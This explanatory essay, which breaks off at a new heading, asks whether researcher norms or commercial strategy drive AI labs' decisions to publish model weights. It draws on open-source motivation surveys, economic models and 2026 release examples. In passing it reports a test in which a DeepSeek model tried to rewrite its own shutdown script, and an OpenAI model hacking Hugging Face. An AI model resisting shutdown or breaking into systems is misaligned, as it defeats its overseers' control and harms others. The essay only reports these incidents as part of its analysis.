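# Do researcher norms or firm strategy drive decisions to release powerful model weights?

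## What is decided when a lab releases weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model has billions or trillions of them, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Some labs (the companies and research groups that build such models) publish the weights of their strongest models for anyone to download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface (API), which is called hosted access.

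People disagree about why labs make different choices about releasing weights. One explanation is researcher norms, the expectations researchers share about what they ought to publish or withhold. Another is firm strategy, meaning that labs choose what to release based on how it will affect revenue, rivals, costs and regulation. A third is that norms influence decisions, but only because labs must hire and keep the people who hold them. The answer matters to anyone who wants labs to release powerful models more carefully, because appeals to professional duty will achieve little in a lab that bases the decision on revenue.

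### Open weights, open source and permanence

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves the stricter term "open source" for models that come with their training data and code, so that other people can replicate and study them. OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, meets that standard. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese lab DeepSeek are only open-weight. The chip maker NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall in between, because NVIDIA releases much but not all of the data behind them.

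Few prominent releases meet the stricter standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that shipped the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. James Landay, a computer scientist interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), calls weights without data "open distribution". A scientific norm of sharing would seem to cover the data and code as well, since nobody can check or rebuild the work without them, so a lab that publishes only weights falls short of that norm. Its researchers may still hold the norm sincerely, because training data can expose a lab to copyright claims, which gives even a researcher who would like to share it reason to hesitate.

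A lab cannot take back released weights once others have downloaded them. A company that provides only hosted access can still filter requests, close an abuser's account, retrain the model or switch it off. In 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control order to make Anthropic take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline for a time. Such an order could not have retrieved copies that people had already downloaded. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) also notes that developers cannot recall a downloaded model, and adds that users can often remove its guardrails easily.

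A lab that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but once it publishes them it cannot undo the release. If a company stops releasing weights, the change therefore affects only its later models.

### Staged release and pre-release evaluation

Staged release is one way to add caution before the permanent step of publishing weights. The lab widens access in steps, by model size or by group of users, with a check before each step. OpenAI made the idea famous in 2019 with GPT-2, whose full weights it held back for nine months. More recently, the Chinese lab MiniMax opened its new flagship model, M4, for hosted use on 3 December 2026. According to TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, an entry in a software directory, the company has promised to publish the weights once its own and outside testers have checked the model for safety, which it expects to take some weeks. MiniMax has also reduced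 some cybersecurity abilities in the public version and will give a separate Cyber edition only to approved security research institutions. The wait for the weights is a real stage only if a bad test result would stop the release. Otherwise, it is just a release lag, the time between announcing a model and publishing its weights.

Pre-release evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before others get access to it. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's testers ask three questions in order: what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

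A model's safeguards depend on how people get it, because the provider's filters apply to a hosted model but not to a downloaded copy. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that when the safety organisation Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model in late 2026, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without provider-side guardrails and 12% of the time with them. A lab that tested only its hosted service would therefore underestimate how often the released model behaves this way. A worst-case fine-tuning test goes further, with testers retraining the model toward harmful skills, as a misuser might, and measuring the result.

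### Five choices and who makes them

What people call "the decision to open-source" a model involves at least five choices: whether to publish weights, for which model, when, under what licence, and after what tests. Labs publish little about who makes each choice, so outsiders mostly have to infer it from the knowledge and authority the choice requires.

The founder or chief executive decides whether to release weights at all, with the board's backing if the model was very expensive. Researchers can argue or threaten to leave. These decisions are sometimes reversed quickly. At Amazon's re:Invent conference in 2025, Matt Garman, who runs its cloud business, was sceptical about the economics of open weights. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, gives his view as "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." At the same conference a year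 later, Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model. Amazon (2026) explains that customers had said open weights put them in control of their AI.

Research leads and product managers have more say over which model is released, because they know how the versions differ and which ones customers pay for. On 16 November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a flagship model with 2.4 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), and kept it closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Less than three weeks later, it published the weights of a much smaller related model designed for local use, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Anyone counting "open labs" therefore has to specify which models they are counting.

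Deciding when to release weights involves engineers, safety reviewers and whoever plans the launch. In September 2026, RedMonk put the usual release lag at 10 to 14 days for Chinese models and often a hundred days or more for American ones, if the weights were released at all. Ergo has since broken that pattern by releasing weights on the day of the announcement. RedMonk attributes early delays to safety reviews and considers today's more likely to be commercial, but this is an analyst's interpretation and hard to check because outsiders can see a delay without seeing its cause. Some delays also have more routine causes, such as further training. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French company published the weights on 29 October after three weeks of extra training that raised the model's coding and cyber-defence scores.

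Lawyers play a leading part in choosing the licence. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Amazon wrote its own for Ergo. In the previous Qwen generation, Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter model under the standard Apache open-source licence but put commercial restrictions on the 2.4-trillion-parameter one. The choice also has regulatory effects, since the EU's AI Act exempts some models under free and open-source licences from part of its paperwork. Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, calls the licence the part of that release that matters under the Act. It is less clear how enforceable any of these licences are, because open-source licences rest on copyright and, as RedMonk points out, the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights.

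Testing requires safety researchers, sometimes outside evaluators, and somebody with the authority to act on a bad result. Under DeepSeek's written policy, a committee must approve the company's more capable models before their weights are released. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* lists at least seven members, from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The people who build the models are one of these seven groups, but their place on the committee doesn't show their full influence, because the formal vote comes after researchers have chosen what to build and written up what it can do.

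Governments can influence any of these five decisions. In late July 2026 the White House floated a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, which would have changed what a Chinese lab gains by releasing its weights. According to Mozilla, Washington debated the ban and decided against it.

### Who publishes what in December 2026

The strongest models are closed. Anthropic withholds the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI those of its GPT-6 models. Google withholds Gemini's weights but publishes those of the smaller Gemma models, which it derives from Gemini. The leading open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released on 4 November. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted back from 3 December to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each open model's score. This put Kimi 93 days behind and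 Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, 177 days behind. (Labs may have had private models at that level earlier, so the true gap could be larger.) Other open-weight models include Mistral Large 4, GLM 5.3 from China's Z.ai, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Inkling 2 Small from the American start-up Thinking Machines, and Meta's Muse Spark Open, which followed a period when Meta kept its best model closed. DeepSeek still publishes weights, though since 3 December it has set safety conditions on its most capable ones. Alibaba now has a closed flagship and smaller open models. MiniMax published the weights of M3.1 Flash in October, but in early December it had only promised those of M4.

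### What it means to drive a decision

The researcher-norms explanation is that a lab publishes or withholds weights because the people who build its models, who may include executives who started as researchers, believe that they ought to. The firm-strategy explanation is that a lab does so because its management expects the firm to benefit. The benefit may come from the model itself or from a complement, a product that sells better when another product is cheap. For example, Amazon gives Ergo away and also rents out the computers to run it. Few customers own such computers because the model's files are so large. TrustList's *Ergo* puts them at between 626 gigabytes and 2.22 terabytes, depending on numerical precision.

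Researcher norms and firm strategy are both present in nearly every lab, so showing that one of them exists does not show that it drives the decision to release weights. A factor drives the decision if changing it, while the other stays fixed, would change the outcome. Suppose Amazon's researchers had cared nothing for openness, but its customers and rivals had been the same. If Amazon would still have released Ergo, norms did not drive the release.

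Under this definition, both factors can drive the same decision. If a lab publishes only when its researchers want to and the business can afford it, removing either condition stops the release. Neither factor drives the decision if either would have been enough alone, because removing one changes nothing. Such releases are probably common, and they are poor evidence for either explanation. The informative cases are those in which norms and commercial interests conflict. The answer may also vary across the five choices, with researchers' convictions determining whether a lab publishes and commercial interests determining which model it releases and when.

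Hiring complicates the phrase "stays fixed". If researchers will leave a lab that stops publishing, then publishing is in the firm's interest, and the decision to publish could be classed entirely as strategy. A clearer test holds the firm's commercial circumstances fixed (its products, rivals, funding and regulators) but lets its assessment of its own interest change. A norm that changes this assessment by making staff harder to keep then counts as driving the decision.

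The explanations come apart under three kinds of change:

| What changes | Researcher norms drive release | Firm strategy drives release | Norms act through hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness becomes costly | The lab keeps publishing and bears the loss | The lab closes the models that earn money and may go on publishing others | The lab keeps publishing as long as losing researchers would cost it more |
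| Researchers change, the business does not | Policy follows the new people's views | Policy stays as it was | Policy shifts if the new people care less about publishing or are easier to replace |
| The lab has nothing to sell | It publishes anyway | It publishes only for some other return, such as investment or state support | It publishes if that attracts recruits it needs |

Real cases rarely fit a row cleanly. Researchers often leave just as a new chief executive arrives with a new business plan, and then the staffing row cannot separate the explanations. The bottom row is weak because "some other return" can cover almost anything. RedMonk lists several ways in which free weights might pay, among them hardware sales, cloud business, venture funding and Chinese state money, including an $8 billion national AI investment fund. With a list that long, someone can find a commercial motive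 for any release after it happens. The strategy explanation is testable only if its defenders say which return a given lab is after and what the lab would do if that return disappeared.

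## The case that researcher norms drive release

Academic science and free software both had norms about sharing long before large language models existed, and many AI researchers come from one or both communities. According to the norms explanation, they brought those norms with them into the labs.

### Where the expectation to share comes from

In a 1942 essay, the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he thought governed science. Under the one he called communism, which later writers usually call communalism, scientific findings belong to the community. The discoverer gets credit but no right to control what others do with the finding, and secrecy breaks the norm. In his account, scientists are not unusually generous, but the profession rewards those who publish with recognition, so ambitious scientists follow the norm too. A researcher who publishes to become known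 may therefore be doing what Merton described, which makes norms and self-interest hard to distinguish.

Programmers developed a sharing ethic of their own. *Carrots and Rainbows* (von Krogh, Haefliger and colleagues, 2012) traces open-source software to the free software movement that Richard Stallman founded. Its members considered it immoral to run software that users could not inspect, modify and share. Stallman wrote the General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a changed version of a program to pass on the same freedoms. *Why Hackers Do What They Do* (Lakhani and Wolf, 2005) describes solving problems, having fun and sharing code as parts of a single "hacker" identity, a word this community uses for an enthusiast, not a criminal. Of the open-source developers surveyed, 83% agreed that the hacker community was a primary source of their identity.

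Neither tradition automatically applies to weights. Merton's norm is about findings, and a lab can publish its methods while keeping the model private. In an interview with Stanford HAI, James Landay credits nearly every major advance in AI architecture, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models), to published research that others could examine and build on. This is a good argument for publishing papers. Google described the transformer in a 2017 paper, and other groups built on it because they could afford to train their own models. The argument extends to weights only if outsiders cannot check or extend a result without the model itself. That is mostly true when a model costs millions of dollars to train, so people who hold the scientific norm have a reason to apply it to weights.

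### Why people contribute to open-source software

The best evidence on how sharing norms affect behaviour comes from open-source software, where researchers have spent more than twenty years asking contributors about their motives. Most of them separate intrinsic motivation (doing something for its own sake) from extrinsic motivation (doing it for a reward). That division is too coarse for the question of weights. Lakhani and Wolf count both enjoyment and acting on principle as intrinsic, so a finding that intrinsic motives dominate may only mean that programming is fun. It is more useful to separate enjoyment, obligation, reputation and pay. Only obligation is a norm in the strict sense, although a reputation depends on what the community admires. (Economists also treat reputation as a signal to employers.)

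Lakhani and Wolf surveyed 684 developers from 287 projects on SourceForge, a website that hosted open-source projects. They emailed the survey in October 2001 and April 2002, and about a third of the recipients replied. Each respondent chose up to three reasons for contributing to a particular project. The most common, chosen by 59%, was needing the software themselves, at work or elsewhere. Respondents chose enjoyment more often than obligation, and obligation much more often than reputation. When Lakhani and Wolf grouped people with similar answers, 19% were in a group motivated mainly by a debt to the community and a belief that source code should be open. That is a reasonable estimate of how many contributors a sharing norm directly motivates, by their own account. The belief that code should be open was about as common among paid contributors (31%) as among volunteers (35%), so people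 can evidently hold the norm while being paid.

The reasons people give for contributing don't necessarily predict how much they contribute. Lakhani and Wolf also tested which survey answers predicted how many hours people had worked on the project in the past week. Feeling creative had the largest effect. The effects of pay and liking the team were each about half as large, and the effect of wanting a reputation among open-source developers was about a third as large. Neither the belief that code should be open nor the sense of obligation was among the significant predictors. Together, the predictors explained only 18% of the variation in hours, so the survey did not capture most of what makes people work hard on open source.

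Roberts, Hann and Slaughter (2006), in *Understanding the Motivations, Participation, and Performance of Open Source Software Developers*, had better data on what people did. They surveyed 288 developers on three projects of the Apache Software Foundation, the organisation behind the Apache web server, and measured each person's contributions from four years of the projects' own archives. Developers who received pay or wanted status contributed more than average, while enjoyment had no significant effect. Yet the same developers rated enjoyment far above status. In the online appendix, the average ratings for the Apache community are 4.0 for fun and 2.2 for status, on an importance scale from 1 to 5. Either people understate how much status matters to them, or the few who care about it contribute a great deal. The study has a large gap as evidence about norms, because none of its ten rating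 questions about motives asked whether developers felt obliged to share or believed that code should be open.

By 2020 open source had become a normal part of the software industry. In *The Shifting Sands of Motivation*, Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues (2021) put questions from the early surveys to 242 contributors, most of them recruited through social media. Reputation had risen from last of ten reasons in Lakhani and Wolf's ranking to fifth in the comparable list, while needing the software for oneself had fallen. Support for openness depended heavily on how the researchers asked about it. 80% of respondents agreed with the statement that source code should be open. But when they explained their motives in their own words, earlier in the questionnaire and before seeing any list, only 13% gave an ideological reason for starting to contribute and 9% for continuing. Mentions of pay rose from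 12% for starting to 17% for continuing.

These figures may mean that belief in openness is easy to endorse but motivates few people. Von Krogh and colleagues offer an account of motives that gives norms more weight. They reviewed 40 articles on open-source motivation and sorted the motives into ten categories, but they thought that this literature, with its focus on individuals and their rewards, did not explain why volunteers write high-quality software or go to the trouble of creating licences and foundations. Drawing on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, they proposed that developers belong to a social practice and try over many years to live up to its standards of excellence. On this view, a programmer may share code simply because that is how people in the practice do good work, and never think of it as a motive worth listing. The idea is plausible and makes sense of the licences and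 foundations, but it is hard to test with a questionnaire.

*Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026), the largest and most recent synthesis, pooled 178 correlations from 29 samples, with 9,632 contributors to open-source software and similar projects. (A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 that they rise and fall together perfectly.) Enjoyment, altruism and identification with the community together had a correlation of 0.21 with effort, compared with 0.28 for reputation, career and money, a difference that could be due to chance. The order reversed for people's stated intention to keep contributing, with 0.49 for the first group of motives and 0.32 for the second. People attached to the community plan to contribute more than they then do, perhaps because volunteers have to find the time, while employers set aside working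 hours for their staff. The reversal is shaky, since it loses statistical significance without one unusually high value from a dissertation.

| Motive | Share naming it in their top three (Lakhani and Wolf) | Response when asked directly (Gerosa and colleagues) | Correlation with effort / with intention to continue (Omidmand and Nosratabadi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 45% | 91% agreed | 0.24 / 0.40 |
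| Obligation | 33% (code should be open), 29% (giving back) | 80% agreed (code should be open) | No separate measure; identification with the community, 0.28 / 0.53 |
| Reputation | 11% | Tenth of 21 reasons | 0.26 / 0.36 |
| Pay | Not on the list; about 40% received pay | 28% agreed | 0.25 / 0.25 |

The gap in the obligation row is the main obstacle to settling the matter with these studies. Omidmand and Nosratabadi left ideology out because few studies had measured it and those few defined it in different ways. Researchers therefore know a fair amount about whether enjoyment and pay make people contribute more, and much less about whether believing in openness does. The synthesis also found that people who were paid or valued money tended to enjoy the work slightly more. This eases the worry that money might drive out other motives, including whatever attachment to sharing salaried researchers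 arrived with.

### How far this carries over to model weights

Open-source surveys sample people who already contribute to open projects, so they leave out programmers who think code should stay private. The surveys can show what keeps an open project going, but not that a belief in openness made it open to begin with, and releasing weights is a decision about whether to make something open in the first place.

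Researchers who hold the belief also have much less control over weights than over code written in their spare time. In Lakhani and Wolf's survey, 17% of developers worked on open-source projects during office hours without their supervisor's knowledge. Nobody can release a flagship model that way, because the weights belong to the employer and a researcher who published them without permission would be leaking company property.

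Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that open-source software runs on labour that engineers are free to contribute, while training a model also takes hardware and energy that somebody has to pay for. A rough calculation shows the difference in scale. Lakhani and Wolf valued the average volunteer's work at $354 a week. Training Teuken-7B, a fairly small model from a German research consortium, took 800,000 hours of processor time. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that comes to $1.6 million, or what the average volunteer would contribute in about 87 years.

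Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) described the existing evidence on why people make open models as largely anecdotal. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, they interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects, chosen to cover companies, research institutes and volunteer groups on four continents. Several answers echoed Merton or Stallman. Developers spoke of open science, of reproducing closed models so that others could study them, and of including languages that commercial models cover poorly. Publicly funded developers also felt an obligation to taxpayers. The interviewee at the National Library of Norway, which releases whatever it legally can, said, "We are paid by the government, and so we should do that."

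The commercial interviewees mixed such motives with business ones. A developer at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, described a community of PhD students working 16 hours a day out of passion, and companies that contribute to become famous. At SCB 10X, the innovation arm of a Thai bank, one developer wanted Thai people to have models that understood their culture, while another noted that nobody would know how good a private model was. The interviews show that AI developers, as well as programmers, have norms of sharing. They are weaker evidence that these norms decide anything in a company, because Linåker and colleagues found that the company keeps the final say in the projects it leads. Like the open-source surveys, the study also left out those who had not shared their work, since all 14 projects had already released models.

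*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 524 people who had published at leading AI conferences. A strong majority thought that institutions should review research for possible harms before publishing it. Researcher norms can therefore count against a release as well as for one. A lab that withholds weights may be following its researchers' convictions, which a count of open releases would miss.

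### Groups with little or nothing to sell

If norms can drive release on their own, the clearest signs should come from groups that do not depend on selling models. Four such groups have published large language models along with much of what went into making them.

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord who wanted an open equivalent of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had described in a paper but kept on its own servers. Connor Leahy, one of the founders, gave the group's reasons in a 2021 essay, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* He argued that safety researchers outside the big companies needed large models to study. He added that OpenAI had already shown that such a model worked, so any well-funded group could build one, and withholding another copy would prevent little harm. Because this argument rests on consequences, it would have supported withholding the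 model if Leahy had judged the risks differently. EleutherAI's norm was therefore more conditional than "always publish".

EleutherAI's core members decided what to release. Google lent them chips for the early models, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied the computing for GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters that came out in 2022. EleutherAI published the weights, the training code and the Pile, its large collection of training text. In 2023 a group of authors sued EleutherAI and several companies over books in the Pile. A group that cared only about its own position might then have stopped disclosing its training data, as many companies have. EleutherAI, by then a non-profit institute, instead led work on the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed and public-domain text, and published it in 2025. This is close to what the norms explanation predicts when openness carries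 legal risk, although a non-profit has no shareholders who might object to that risk.

EleutherAI now has more influence through its tools than through its models. Its evaluation software tests language models in a standard way, and its representative told Linåker and colleagues that thousands of users run it in production. The core team keeps control of the software so that changes do not break other people's work. The representative also said that EleutherAI, unlike a company, has no interest in making others depend on it.

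BigScience was much larger. More than 1,000 volunteers from 66 countries and 250 organisations built BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model about the size of GPT-3, and released it in 2022. The French government subsidised the computing on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer. BigScience published the weights and training data, but its licence prohibited certain harmful uses, so here too the researchers' norms included some restraint. Volunteers organised themselves into working groups, but the chief scientific officer of Hugging Face, the company that coordinated the project, had final authority. Hugging Face had between 12 and 45 employees working on the project full time, and only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators. BigScience was a one-off, and its successors are smaller in scope. Hugging Face develops its current SmolLM models internally, with little outside involvement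 before release.

The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, is a non-profit that Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. It decides for itself what to release, though Linåker and colleagues note that the partners and donors who make the work possible have some influence over institutes of this kind. Ai2 has continued to publish OLMo models with their data and code, including versions of OLMo 3 with up to 32 billion parameters in late 2025, and OLMo still met the strict standard for open source in 2026. Publishing the data has had scientific benefits. Two outside researchers, Land and Bartolo, studied odd sequences of text that reliably make models fail, and traced some of the failures to text fragments that had hardly appeared in training, which is far easier to confirm when the training data is public. According to Ai2's interviewee, the finding led to work that improved the institute's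 own models. Merton's norm is supposed to work this way, with discoverers gaining from what others do with their discoveries.

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained Apertus on Alps, a public supercomputer. In September 2025 they released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. Public institutions made the decision to release, and taxpayers covered most of the cost. Apertus thus belongs with the Norwegian library and the German consortium, whose interviewee thought it good to give something back to the public because taxpayers had funded the computing. For such bodies this obligation is partly an institutional rule, so a new director who cared little for openness could not easily start selling the model.

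### What the sponsors wanted

None of these groups paid for its computing by selling models, and those who provided it had interests of their own. Google gains when researchers learn to use its chips, and CoreWeave rents out the kind of hardware it supplied to EleutherAI. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker NVIDIA announced $152 million for Ai2's open models, about half of it from NVIDIA. Artzi, a Cornell professor also employed by Google DeepMind, suggests that NVIDIA benefits when many organisations train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. The governments behind Jean Zay and Alps wanted national expertise and less dependence on American companies. Artzi extends the suspicion to academics, for whom open models are a "lifeline". Professors who argue for openness on principle also need open models for their research.

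The objection is strongest against BigScience. Hugging Face runs the platform on which people share models and data, so almost any open release brings it traffic, and its representative told Linåker and colleagues that lessons from BigScience had shaped that platform. The company had both an interest in the release and the final say over it. Artzi gives a more recent example of how Hugging Face can combine the language of community with its own interests. After an OpenAI model hacked it in 2026, Hugging Face proposed a settlement under which OpenAI would provide $100 million, which Artzi describes as apparently a gift to the platform. Artzi thinks a proposal in a true open-source spirit would not have tied the money to a particular company's site.

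EleutherAI and Ai2 are stronger examples of norms driving release. EleutherAI's volunteers would have had no reason to build a public copy of GPT-3, even with Google's help, if they had not cared about openness. Without support from Google and CoreWeave, they would have had no model to release. The sponsors' interests therefore made the models possible, but the researchers released them because of their own norms. Sponsors may even have been following the same norm. Google lends chips to researchers with the expectation that they will share their results, and French public supercomputers are free for research whose results are published. Neither condition requires researchers to release weights, but both write Merton's norm into the terms of a grant, much as Stallman wrote the programmers' ethic into a licence.

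How much a group releases also helps distinguish the two explanations. A chip maker or cloud company that wants more people to run models needs only the weights to be free. It gains less from publishing training data, which is laborious to prepare and can bring lawsuits. EleutherAI, BigScience, Ai2 and the Apertus team have all published their data or a way to rebuild it, while most companies with open-weight models have not. This pattern fits the norms explanation but does not prove it, since NVIDIA, which sells chips, also publishes much of the data behind its Nemotron models.

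The other limit on this evidence is scale. In 2022 a publicly funded project could still match the size of GPT-3, two years after OpenAI built it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from the summer of 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as Apertus and nearly 90 times as many as the largest OLMo 3. The leading open-weight models of December 2026 all come from companies. Landay wants universities to build leading-edge models themselves, because they can work to longer timelines than a product cycle and pursue questions with no clear path to revenue. That would put more powerful weights under the control of people with scientific norms, but only if someone paid for it. Artzi also raises the possibility that even today's strong open models were cheaper to build than they look. If their makers trained them partly on the outputs of closed models, as some closed labs allege, those makers have been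 "hitchhiking" on their rivals' spending.

Money may not be the only obstacle. EleutherAI's representative told Linåker and colleagues that running BigScience by committee took a lot of work and time and seemed a poor way to govern a research project. A company with one chief executive and a large budget can move faster, which also attracts people. Some of BigScience's contributors later took its code and techniques to Mistral and Cohere, where the company decides whether to release the weights.

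## The case that firm strategy drives release

Companies pay for the strongest open-weight models and have to justify the expense. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2002) argue that a company should release proprietary code if doing so raises its profit on a related product by more than the code would have earned had it stayed closed. The same reasoning applies to model weights. A firm that is too small to compete, or far behind the leader, gives up little by releasing a model, so a release can make commercial sense for that firm even if it would be a mistake for the leader.

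Firms can also publish part of what they know. Henkel (2006), in *Selective revealing in open innovation processes*, analysed 268 survey responses about embedded Linux, the version of Linux that runs inside devices. On average, firms gave away about half of the code they had developed and protected the rest. In return, they received informal development help from other firms. Alexy, George and Salter (2013), in *Cui Bono?*, define selective revealing as the voluntary and irrevocable disclosure of chosen resources that the firm could have kept to itself. They expect more of it where a firm's knowledge is separable, because the firm can publish one part without exposing the others.

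An AI lab's knowledge separates easily. People can run downloaded weights without the training data, the training code or the engineering that lets the lab serve millions of users cheaply. Publishing the weights and keeping the rest is just what selective revealing would lead one to expect. (Alexy and colleagues offer theory illustrated with cases, so they do not show how often firms behave this way.)

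### Cheapening a complement

Lerner and Tirole give the example of Intel, whose profits should rise if Linux replaces Windows on personal computers. Linux is free, so buyers have more to spend on the processor. Nvidia is in the same position with AI models, since anyone who downloads one needs chips to run it.

The motive can also be defensive. According to Alexy and colleagues, the drug company Merck put human gene sequences into a public database so that no specialist supplier could monopolise something Merck needed for its products. A company that uses AI in its own products, as Meta does, has a similar reason to want free models available.

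A firm that releases weights to sell more of a complementary product also helps its rivals. A business can run Nvidia's models on another company's chips, and IBM's on another company's servers. Lerner and Tirole expected corporate subsidies for open source to stay limited for this reason, unless the companies that benefited shared the cost. The complement motive should therefore be strongest for a firm that dominates the market for the complement, as Nvidia does with AI chips.

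### Catching up with a leader

A lab with the second-best model cannot charge much for it, so it loses little by giving the weights away. The release also puts pressure on the leader to lower its prices. In September 2026, RedMonk put the cost of using Moonshot's Kimi K3 at roughly half the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and a third of the cost of Claude Fable 5.

Economists had described this pattern in software before large language models existed. Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes built a mathematical model of competition between software firms and found that firms with low-quality products were generally more likely to open some of their technology. Netscape did so in the 1990s, when Microsoft was driving its browser out of the market.

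Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, apply similar reasoning to AI. A developer chooses how open to make its model, another firm adapts the model for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. In slightly simplified notation, the developer's payoff is:

payoff = [eω + d(1 − ω)]R − aω − cR(1 − ω) − p

Here ω is openness, from 0 (unreleased) to 1 (fully open), and R is the revenue from the adapted product. As the developer opens the model, its share of that revenue falls from d towards zero and its reputational gain rises towards e. The model's initial performance, a, also determines the cost of documenting and releasing it. Hosting costs are c per unit of revenue, and p is a regulatory penalty that applies only below a legal threshold of openness.

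A developer that opens its model gives up some of its share of the revenue, but it saves on hosting and makes the model cheaper for another firm to adapt, which raises the total revenue. If the model is weak, most of that revenue comes from the other firm's improvements, so the developer benefits from some openness. A strong model sells well without those improvements, so the developer does better by keeping it closed. Norms could still affect the decision, because the reputation a lab gains from openness depends on whether people admire openness.

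Qiu and colleagues compared this result with actual releases and found that better-performing models had a higher proportion of closed components. That fits the catching-up mechanism, but the cause could run the other way, because a lab that charges for its model has more money to improve the next one. Watching what a lab does when its position changes would be more informative. *Open Weight Durability*, a blog post from September 2026, predicts that a Chinese lab that overtook Claude and GPT would stop releasing its weights. Its author thinks the leaders of open labs are sincere but would release less if closing became valuable enough.

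### Setting a standard and drawing outside improvements

Companies sometimes give technology away so that others will build on it. IBM released the core of its Eclipse programming tool, and other firms abandoned their own tools to adapt it. Eclipse became the standard even on the platforms of IBM's rivals, and IBM gained many more users it could sell related products to, as Alexy and colleagues recount.

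Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, looked for such motives in 43 AI software projects donated between 2018 and 2022 to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. Osborne read companies' pitches and announcements, interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation employees, and received questionnaire replies about 16 of the projects. All 16 respondents said that attracting contributors was important, while 88% cared about adoption and 63% about influence over industry standards. One maintainer of Kedro, a data-science tool from a consulting firm, thought senior managers had agreed to open-source it only because clients worried about what would happen if the team disappeared.

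Osborne concludes that company strategy matters most in decisions to donate projects. The replies about who made those decisions are less decisive. Of 16 respondents, seven said managers, six said developers, and two said people who were both. Several developers also said they wanted to give something back. Commercial benefits and developers' norms evidently supported many of the same donations, so the donations are weak evidence for either explanation.

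Firms do not always get these benefits. Meta gave PyTorch, its widely used software for building AI models, to a foundation in 2022, and some of Osborne's interviewees saw this as an attempt to finish off Google's rival TensorFlow. Osborne cites research by Yue and Nagle showing no net increase in activity on the project after the change, with chip makers contributing more and Meta less. Netscape fared worse with its browser code, which, according to Lerner and Tirole, attracted only about two dozen contributions from outside developers in its early period.

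Open weights also may not attract improvements the way open-source code does. Outsiders can correct a line of code and send it back, but they usually turn a model into a separate version of their own. Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in August 2026, which shows wide adoption but not how much Alibaba learned from them. *Open Weight Durability* accepts that outside developers once did valuable work, such as writing software to run models efficiently. It argues that this is a weaker reason to publish weights now, because models have become so alike that the same tools work with closed ones.

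Even competitors can gain from sharing when they need the same technologies in different proportions. In *The Jukebox Mode of Innovation*, also from 2006, Henkel analysed two firms that need the same two technologies but to different degrees. Each can work on the technology it needs most and use what the other publishes. AI labs might share methods in this way, but this is a weaker reason to publish the finished weights of a flagship model, which contain the results of all a lab's work.

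### Gaining regulatory goodwill

The penalty p in Qiu and colleagues' equation represents what a lab loses by not qualifying for exemptions like the one in the EU's AI Act. This penalty gives a lab whose model falls just short of the legal definition of "open" a reason to publish a little more, but a lab that earns a great deal from a closed model will accept the penalty and keep the model closed.

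This incentive is probably small for powerful models. Qiu and colleagues note that the Act's exemption does not cover models that a company sells. The Act also denies the most important relief to models it classes as posing systemic risk, a category aimed at the most capable ones. The incentive may well affect the choice of licence for a smaller model.

Goodwill can also mean political support. When the White House floated its ban on Chinese models, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter opposing restrictions on open models. IBM, Microsoft and Mistral were among the first signatories. Google and OpenAI joined a day later, and 235 companies had signed by the end of the week. Anthropic was not on the original list, and RedMonk does not name it among the later signatories. Firms that gain from open models were willing to defend them politically, but this doesn't show that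 any of them had released weights to win political support.

### Why the best strategy can change

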